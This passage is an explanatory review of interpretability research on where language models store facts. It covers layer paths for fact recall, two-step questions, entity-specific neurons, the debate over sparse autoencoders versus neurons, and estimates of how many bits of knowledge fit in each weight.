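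Locking shows when the name needs no more processing. The researchers take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copy them into every higher layer, while the model processes the other tokens as usual. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no processing beyond that layer. In their illustration, the lowest layer where this works is layer 9. When they lock the name too early, the model continues with something like "The".

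Isolating shows whether a chosen set of layers is enough. Only these layers process Merkel's vectors, and each receives the output of the previous one in the set. The skipped layers get the vectors from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" because information can pass from the name to the word "is" at every layer. If the skipped layers still held Merkel's vectors, information about her could get through there.

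A greedy search then builds the path:

1. Start with the vectors that the model looks up for "Angela Merkel" before its first layer.
2. Send them straight to the highest layer that still lets the model answer "German".
3. From that layer's output, jump ahead as far as possible again.
4. Stop when the name is ready, which the researchers check by locking it.

In the Merkel illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails because it makes the model answer "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes to layer 8.

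They ran this on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, using only facts that the model got right and whose answer was a single token. They then looked for an alternative path by allowing jumps past the layer where the name is normally ready.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer at which the name is ready (mean) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path (mean) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
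| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path (mean) | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends (mean) | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the starting vectors as a step, and layers are numbered from 0. Llama's paths end at layer 4.61 on average, so they could average up to 6.61 steps. They average 5.91, so they skip 0.7 of a layer on average, and two-thirds of them skip none. Qwen's paths skip two layers on average. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen's main paths well, but not most of Llama's.

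In Llama, the name needs no further processing after about layer 5, which is surprisingly early. Agarwal found that in the closely related Llama-3-8B, the subject starts to control the last token only around layer 20. Between these layers, the vector at the name can stay unchanged until attention reads it. Larger models can also process knowledge early. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2026) found in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* that Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers.

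### What the failure rates measure

Is the finished vector, the one at the name when the path ends, all that the rest of the model needs? Hochman and colleagues ran four tests, and these are the percentages of cases in which the model failed to give the right answer:

| Vectors at the name | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path runs normally, then Gates in all later layers | 99.5 | 94.95 | 99.4 | 94.35 |
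| Finished vector in later layers, Gates in all earlier ones | 44.5 | 76.6 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Finished vector in path layers and later layers, Gates in skipped ones | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.2 | 64.55 |
| Finished vector in every layer | 37.0 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

When Gates replaces the finished vector, a high failure rate means that the model needs that vector. In the other tests, a high rate means that the vector isn't enough by itself. The paper's text also gives a success rate for Llama, where the finished vector in the later layers restores the answer for almost 56% of the main paths (100 minus the failure rate of 44.5). The 56.05 in the Qwen column is a failure rate, so the test succeeded in only about 44% of cases for Qwen.

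The finished vector is therefore almost always necessary but often not sufficient. Running the path and then locking the name gives the right answer in every case, because the search accepts only paths that pass this check. When the vectors in the path layers are also replaced with those from Gates, Llama fails in 44.5% of cases, so the original vectors in those layers must do more than lead up to the finished one. Misleading information from Gates can't be the whole reason, since Llama still fails in 37% of cases when every layer has the finished vector and none has a vector from Gates. The likely explanation is that other tokens use information from the name while it is still being processed. In a direct test, half of Llama's main paths and 64% of Qwen's needed at least one path layer to pass information to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, layer 0 already had to do so, which doesn't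 fit well with the idea that enrichment finishes before anything uses the result.

The model may not have to identify Merkel first. The researchers could decode the full name from the vectors along only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, though their decoding method could have missed it in the others.

### Is the fact itself spread out?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers, and call the view that specific MLPs hold them "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments show only that recalling a fact takes several layers. They acknowledge that a layer on the path could extract part of the fact from its weights, prepare the vector for that extraction, or convert the result into a form that other tokens can read. Suppose that layer 2 joins "Angela" and "Merkel", layer 4 holds the fact and layer 6 converts it. The search would return all three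 layers, although only one holds the fact. The two operations also can't separate MLPs from attention, because they act on whole layers. A model that guesses "German" from the sound of the name would also have a path.

The greedy search doesn't try every combination of layers. A jump that fails on its own might work if the search skipped different layers after it, so some paths may be longer than necessary. The search also misses alternatives. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative path gave another path that worked, so redundancy is probably more common than the table shows.

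Using Gates's vectors in the skipped layers could distort the paths too, because it gives the model contradictory information. The researchers repeated the search with Merkel's most recent vector in those layers instead. The main paths stayed almost the same length (5.88 steps instead of 5.91 in Llama), as did the alternative ones. But Llama's alternative paths now ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, and Qwen's at 20.87 instead of 18.06. The number of steps seems to be a real property of the task, while the location of the alternative paths depends a good deal on the method. The main paths still ended at the same layer, but this isn't very informative because the search sets that limit in advance.

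It is unclear whether models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs. Hochman and colleagues compare these paths to self-repair, which other researchers had found in different parts of the process. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described "backup heads", which take over when the heads that normally do a job are disabled. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model make up for a removed layer. In those cases the model compensated on its own, whereas Hochman and colleagues sent the vectors along the alternative path themselves. They say that these paths could be leftovers from training. Locking shows only that the model can do without them, because it tests whether "German" stays the top word, not whether it becomes less probable.

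If someone tries to delete a fact by disabling the layers on its main path, the model might still reach the answer through a previously unused path, so a deletion that passes a simple test may be incomplete. The paper doesn't try this.

The researchers also made no edits to test their explanation of the mismatch between tracing and editing. They suggest that an edit works by changing a stage the name has to pass through. This doesn't easily explain edits in layers above the one where the name is ready, which fit the account of Makelov and colleagues better.

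### When a question needs two facts

The depth at which a model can recall a fact matters more when one answer depends on another. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing down any steps, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless it has memorised a shortcut. The early layers can start looking up Austin if the prompt names Texas, but if it names Dallas, the model may get to Texas only after those layers have run. It can't go back to them, so some later layer must then also be able to get from Texas to Austin.

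In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable units, and followed how these units affected each other. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Texas units in the real model and activated California units instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Besides this two-step route, the model also had a shortcut to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this example is a favourable one.

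*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) followed the same prompt through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and estimated which words each vector would make more likely later. "Texas" was among the top words at "Dallas" from layer 6. It reached the last token at layer 23, and "Austin" followed there at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Similar replacements worked for 92% of 40 pairs of cities.

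The same exchange at the last token produced the new capital in at most 8% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model gets the capital from Texas at "Dallas", and doesn't use the Texas that is readable at the last token. That is plausible, but on the Dallas prompt the last-token exchange made the model answer "California". The exchange may only have made that word a more likely answer, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the model was using Texas at that token.

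Gemma got only 25 of the 46 questions about US cities right. In most of its errors on these and on similar questions about world cities, it gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. It may have reached the intermediate answer in too late a layer to look up the second fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested two-step questions on two other models. Shi replaced the vector at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, with the model's own vector for the right country. Doing so in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, while naming the country in the question gave 22–34%. Replacing the vector in late layers didn't help. The second fact was in the model, but the intermediate answer had been computed too late to retrieve it. Shi argues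 that fine-tuned facts fail in two-step questions for a related reason (see the case on fine-tuning).

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented facts, and their results are the clearest evidence that depth matters. The model saw every fact by itself, but only some of them in two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions if it had already used the second fact in such questions. When it had seen the second fact only by itself, it stayed near chance, even though it knew both facts.

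According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because the lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only learn to pass it on. Training the upper layers to look up the missing facts from intermediate vectors helped a good deal. Giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four worked for every type of two-step question, because the model could then reuse what it had learned in its lower layers.

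## A neuron for Barack Obama: facts in single neurons and across many

Hochman and colleagues worked with whole layers, and each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 14,000 neurons in its MLP, so their results don't show whether recalling a fact takes a handful of neurons or thousands. If one neuron stored all of a model's information about Barack Obama, someone could correct or delete that information by changing about ten thousand weights out of several billion.

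### Knowledge neurons and 1,500 athletes

In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for a single fact. They asked a model for the same fact in several wordings, kept the neurons that contributed to the answer every time, and called them knowledge neurons. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answers. Using different wordings helps exclude neurons that respond only to a certain phrase. But every wording has the same answer, so the method could also keep a neuron that raises the score of "German" for any German person.

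In a 2023 project called Fact Finding, a Google DeepMind team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia-2.8b looks up which sport an athlete plays. The team used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

To answer, the model has to recognise a combination of words, since many people are called Michael, and Jordan is also a country. One neuron can do this. Suppose its key gives 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", and the neuron subtracts 1.5 from the total and sets negative results to zero. It then outputs 0.5 for Michael Jordan, and 0 for Michael Jackson or the country. In the simplest design, the model would have one such neuron for each athlete.

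The team found that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 together looked up the sport, which could then be read from the vector at the name with a simple linear calculation. But the team couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. Cutting the connections between the layers broke the lookup, so the layers weren't just repeating the same job.

The team's best guess was that there is little more to find. The name "Babe Ruth" doesn't suggest baseball, so a model has to memorise the pair, and it can do that without intermediate steps that people could interpret. The team also guessed that models such as GPT-3 know more facts than they have neurons, which would rule out a separate neuron for every fact. It recommended treating the early layers as a large lookup table and studying the vectors they produce. The attempt was thorough, but it covered only one model and one kind of fact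 with three possible answers, and failing to find a structure doesn't prove that none exists.

### Looking for Obama's neuron

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, 2026) looked for neurons specific to a person or place rather than to a single fact. They kept the name the same and varied the attribute, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron that is active on all of these prompts can't simply be raising the score of one answer.

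They measured each neuron's activity at the last token of the name. Because some neurons are always more active than others, they converted the activity into a standard score z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Suppose one neuron has z-values of 9, 10 and 11 on three Obama prompts, and another has 1, 9 and 20. Both average 10, but the first scores about 122 and the second only about 13 because its values vary more. The highest-ranked neuron in the model is the candidate "entity cell" for Obama. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

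The researchers did this for 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. The top neuron usually stayed the same when Obama's name was misspelled, when "FBI" was spelled out, and when Paris was written in several scripts.

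However, some neuron will always rank first, whether or not it affects the model's output. The researchers used only two prompts per entity, and the model has more than half a million neurons, so some will have almost the same activity on both prompts by chance. Showing that these neurons affect the output therefore requires changing their activity.

In one test, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of the Obama neuron, which is in layer 2, by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that uses its performance with unfamiliar names as a baseline. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons are necessary for recall, but the test goes further than removing a neuron's contribution, which multiplying by zero would do. Multiplying by −3 reverses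 the neuron's usual output and triples its strength, which could disrupt later layers even if the model could recall the facts without the neuron.

The other test tried to bring facts back. The researchers replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the token X the average vector of many entities. They then set a single neuron to the activity it has for Obama. The answer counted as right if its first token was among the model's top five. They used 109 questions that the model got right by this standard when it saw the name:

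- With only the average vector, the model got 1.8% right.
- With another entity's neuron, it also got 1.8% right.
- With the matching neuron, it got 63.3% right.

That is a striking difference for one neuron, and activating up to five helped only one more entity. But the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the usual difference from the average, and reported the best one. They acknowledge that this may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

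The effects were weaker in the six other models. The closest was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model, which kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons passed the suppression test. In the related Qwen3-8B, the Obama test was noisy enough that the researchers showed London and Paris instead. Models from other families did much worse:

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression (out of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
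|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injection column counts entities instead of questions and uses a different criterion from the one behind the 63.3% figure. Only 5 of the 200 candidates in Llama passed both tests, compared with 75 in Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo, the best of the others, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall about the entity used for comparison. Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data might explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Their result for Qwen2.5 is convincing, but we shouldn't expect every model to have an Obama neuron.

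### An address or the facts themselves

A neuron that identifies Obama may or may not store facts about him. The vector it writes to the residual stream might contain directions for "Hawaii", "Michelle" and "Democratic", in which case the neuron would store some of the facts. Or the vector might contain only a kind of label that later MLPs use to look up the facts.

The injection test can't determine whether the neuron stores the facts about Obama or only a label for him, because every later layer still runs after the researchers activate the neuron. Yona and colleagues prefer the label explanation, and describe the neurons as access points to facts that are spread over other parts of the model. The neurons' position in early layers fits this explanation. A more direct test would activate the Obama neuron while holding the later MLPs at X to their activity for an unknown name. If the model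 still answered correctly, the facts would have to come from the neuron's own output or from later attention layers.

Some of these neurons don't identify a single entity. In the list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid shares its top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activity, so these neurons may respond mostly to that word. This can't explain the neuron for the FBI, whose short and full names end differently.

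A single neuron is also poorly suited to editing individual facts. Turning it up or down changes its whole output, so this can't change the model's answer about Obama's wife without also affecting his birthplace and party. When Yona and colleagues tried to change only the wife, they searched for a full vector to add at the name, with thousands of adjustable numbers, and penalised changes to six other facts. Suppressing the neuron makes the model act as if it had forgotten Obama, but if the facts are in later layers, suppression doesn't remove them.

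### Features that a second model learns

Many researchers responded to the trouble with neurons by looking for a different unit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example of why. Suppose a model has three neurons, and uses neurons 1 and 2 together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Neuron 1 then responds to both cats and chairs, which seems to make no sense if you look at it alone. Each concept corresponds to a pair of neurons, and 100 neurons would allow 4,950 pairs.

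A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such combinations. It takes a vector x from the model, converts it into a longer list of numbers f, the "features", and then tries to rebuild x from them. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give, the features are

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b and c are constant vectors, and g is a non-linear function such as ReLU. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately with only a few features active at a time. In the example, the feature for "cat" could add the activities of neurons 1 and 2 and subtract 1. It would then be 1 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread, so it would represent a single concept even though neither neuron does.

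A transcoder is similar, but it replaces a calculation instead of rebuilding a vector. It is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, again with few features active. Researchers can then follow how one feature leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues used a version of this to trace the step from Dallas to Texas. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trains transcoders for GPT-2's attention layers as well, aiming to replace the whole model with parts that each have one meaning.

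There is evidence that units other than neurons can work better for explaining networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the vision model AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which their activity varies most, and finds that explanations based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable. In language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, so it describes each pattern separately instead of seeking one label for the neuron. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also argues for learned features because of superposition.

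But an SAE or transcoder only approximates the original model, and Arora and colleagues point out that it leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Its features can also be arbitrary. What looks like one concept may split into several features, or a specific feature may take over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. If an SAE has no feature for Obama, the model may still have one that the SAE failed to learn.

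Learned features can also look meaningful when they aren't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reviews work in which SAEs, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so a method that finds concepts in them needs a control. The same warning applies to labels for neurons.

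### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons. Many measured the output of an MLP, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, instead of the activity of each neuron. The difference matters because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, so a model may learn to represent concepts in individual neurons.

They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activity. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

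faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"Nothing" is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one when all its units are set to their averages. If this preference is 0 points, compared with 4 for the full model and 3.8 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95.

Using the neurons' activity instead of the MLPs' output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and neurons were as good as SAE features. Arora and colleagues also repeated a task in which the model is given a city and names the capital of its state. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from city to state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activity. This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units. But the main result, on verb agreement, doesn't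 overturn the negative one from Fact Finding, because verb agreement is a simple rule that applies to countless sentences, while each athlete's sport must be memorised separately.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activity. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

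Much of the difference depends on what counts as one concept. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Cammarata regards these as natural offshoots of one concept, but a stricter judge might count several. The essay acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how much weight weak activity gets.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether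 a neuron would be strongly active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from almost everything else. We also can't learn much about facts from a small rise in average loss, because obscure people make up so little of ordinary text that a model could forget many of them and hardly do worse on average.

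inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects to the 92.2% figure itself. Besides the experts that a token is sent to, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. They kept 7.8% of the other neurons. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of all active neurons. Ranking them all together brought this down to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still a small share.

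inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons do everything needed to predict the next word, including grammar and style, so the figures don't measure how many are involved in one fact. They show that a model can be sparse in percentage terms and still use far more neurons than anyone could inspect by hand.

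Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used, and calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The complaint is reasonable, because people most need an explanation when the text is unfamiliar. Researchers haven't settled which unit to use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on SAEs in June.

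### Spread over many neurons, but readable

The newest evidence on facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap study both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. To read what it adds, they use the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a vector tends to make more likely. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the underlying measurement is made by changing the residual stream slightly at one layer, recording how the final layer responds, and averaging this over many texts.

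Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes "John" more likely when the prompt is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would see two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

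A fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. Suppose a model is predicting Angela Merkel's mother tongue, and her name activates neurons for German politics, Berlin and Central Europe, which add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 to the score of "German". A neuron for languages adds 1 to every language, and "English" gets another 0.8 from elsewhere. "German" then wins by 3.7 to 1.8. It still wins if any one of these neurons is silenced, but without the neurons for both German politics and Berlin, "English" wins by 1.8 to 1.6. Each neuron has a clear meaning, but none is specific to Merkel's mother tongue, and they would have much the same effect for Helmut Kohl.

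The part of this example specific to Merkel is how her name activates those particular neurons, which is close to what the Fact Finding team couldn't explain. The team's negative result is about the lookup in the early layers, while Shone and Dunlap's result is about what neurons contribute to the answer, so both can be right. An Obama neuron would make part of the lookup readable, but so far the evidence for such neurons is strong only in Qwen2.5.

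Hindsight could still bias the judge. Anyone who knows the answer is "German" can link a neuron to it through Berlin, Europe or languages in general, and with enough neurons, some would seem related by chance. A good control is to also give the same judge neurons from an unrelated fact, without revealing which are which.

Even if the labels are right, it is hard to delete only one fact. Silencing the "John" neuron to remove the fact of who wrote the Gospel would probably also make the model less likely to name the password cracker.

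## Synthetic biographies: how many facts fit in a given number of weights

When a fact is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many facts, nobody can count a model's facts by inspecting its neurons. It is easier to measure how much the model has learned and divide by its number of weights. This hardly works with web text, because nobody knows how much information it contains or how often each fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on biographies of invented people.

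### An invented life in bits

A program gives each person a name from a pool of 160 million and picks the other details at random, except for the city where the person works, which follows from the employer. It then writes a sentence for each detail, using one of 50 templates, and puts the sentences in random order. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996".

A random choice among n equally likely values contains log₂ n bits of information, so the content of a biography is known exactly:

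| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model can't guess any of this from the name, as it might guess that Angela Merkel speaks German. But it can know a detail partly. If it gives the right university a probability of 1/300, it has learned nothing about it. If it is certain, it has learned all 8.23 bits, and if it gives the right one a probability of one half, it is one bit short. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these amounts over all N people and divide by the number of weights, P:

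R = (N / P) × [log₂(N₀ / eᵃ) + log₂(S₀ / eᵇ)]

N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details. The model's average loss is a on a person's name and b on their details. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right text. Only names and details count, so learning to write "was born on" doesn't lower either loss.

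Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights must contain at least this much information. The proof requires random data, because someone could write a fixed set of biographies into the program that runs the model, and the weights would then not need to store any of them.

### Two bits per weight

They trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million weights on synthetic biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Models that needed to store at most 1.8 bits per weight learned almost everything. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per weight.

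At 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold 2 billion bits, or about 42 million biographies at 47.6 bits per person. Counting the names too would lower this to about 40 million. After only 100 exposures to each biography, the same model would hold about half as many.

One pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large web crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. They also estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That estimate is much less certain than the figure of 2 bits per weight, because it rests on their belief that about 20 billion words of such text contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even obscure facts would also have to appear often enough in training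 for the model to store them.

The ratio measures what a model has stored, and the next case examines when it can also answer questions about it.

### Rounding, missing MLPs and junk

Companies often shrink a trained model by rounding its weights. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the stored knowledge, even in models filled to capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. The 8-bit weights therefore held the most knowledge per bit of memory, at 0.25 bits, compared with about 0.18 for 4-bit weights and 0.125 for 16-bit ones. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method and suggest that 4-bit models may do better if the rounding is part of training.

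Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without MLPs. With 1,000 exposures these models still stored about 2 bits per weight, so attention layers alone can store facts just as compactly. With 100 exposures the ratio fell by a factor of more than 1.5, so MLPs seem to learn facts faster. These results don't show how a model with both kinds of layer divides facts between them. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without giving figures, that removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This would fit the finding that recalling a fact usually takes several layers.

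The rest of the training data can greatly reduce how many facts a model stores from the biographies it is meant to learn. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the text described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models' capacity for these was up to 20 times lower than without this extra text. After 300 exposures, it was 3 times lower. Extra text that repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people did no harm.

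Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though nothing in the training data explained what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of Wikipedia articles, which a company preparing training data could easily do.

### Why random strings give 3.6 bits

In *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in 2025, Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can hold more, about 3.6 bits per weight. They distinguish what a model has memorised about particular data from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. To measure memorisation alone, they used random strings. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

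The two groups probably differ mainly in what they count. For random strings, everything a model memorises counts. A biography model also has to learn the sentence templates and which words form a name, and it may memorise wording that Allen-Zhu and Li don't count.

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggests how much this could matter. When they gave each person a single fixed text, the ratio fell only slightly below 2. But the ratio excludes the choice and order of the six sentences, which added about 43 bits to each biography. If the models memorised all of this too, they held about 3.5 bits per weight in total, close to the figure for random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li say that models waste capacity on wording in this setting, but they didn't measure how much.

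The figure of 2 bits per weight is more useful for estimating how many facts a model can hold, but it isn't a limit on everything a weight can store.

### An MLP built from a formula

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, try to explain why MLPs can store facts so compactly. They start from the linear memory described earlier, which is also called a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. An MLP compares inputs by the activity of its neurons, so they write its output as

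MLP(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ K(kᵢ, x)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact i, and K measures how similarly the neurons respond to two inputs. The output is the sum of the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the input.

Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP can be written in this form if K corrects for neurons that tend to be active together, using essentially the same covariance matrix as ROME. But the result holds for almost any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not the MLP learned facts about them, so it can't show which facts a trained MLP stores.

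Their analysis centres on the decoding margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. For fact i and a wrong answer vⱼ, it has two parts:

margin = K(kᵢ, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ + Σₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ

The part before the sum is the signal, which comes from the fact itself. The sum is the cross-talk from all the other facts. In the small memory with two French speakers, the signal for Merkel is 1, and Macron and Hugo each contribute −0.7. The margin between German and French is therefore −0.4, so the memory outputs "French".

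Garcia and colleagues' simplest MLP has random first-layer weights and combines its neurons so that K is approximately the square of the dot product. Squaring reduces an overlap of 0.7 to 0.49. The cross-talk for Merkel then shrinks to −0.98, leaving a margin of 0.02, which is just enough for the MLP to answer "German".

Such a small margin helps little in a transformer, because attention passes the MLP a mixture of the right key and other words. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing keys among irrelevant tokens. A transformer whose MLP had stored every fact still made mistakes until the margin was well above zero.

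For random keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

1 − c √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of the input vector and c a constant. The number of weights, W, is proportional to m × d, so the margin stays positive as long as F log F is small enough compared with W. The number of facts therefore grows in proportion to W / log W.

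The logarithm is there because specifying one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits. With a million answers that is 20 bits, and with a billion it is 30. If the number of facts and the number of possible answers both grow from a million to a billion, storing the facts takes about 1,500 times as many weights. The biographies always use 300 universities, so the bits per fact stay constant and the number of facts can grow in direct proportion to the number of weights.

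This theory explains the growth in capacity better than it explains the figure of 2 bits. It assumes that weights are exact real numbers, and when their precision is limited, the construction needs more bits by another logarithmic factor. Even the most compact version needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained in the usual way.

### Swapping the whole memory

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had already shown that a one-layer transformer can take on a new set of facts when its MLP is swapped. Garcia and colleagues used such a swap to edit facts about books and their authors. They trained a new MLP on a list with some of the facts changed, then replaced the old one with it.

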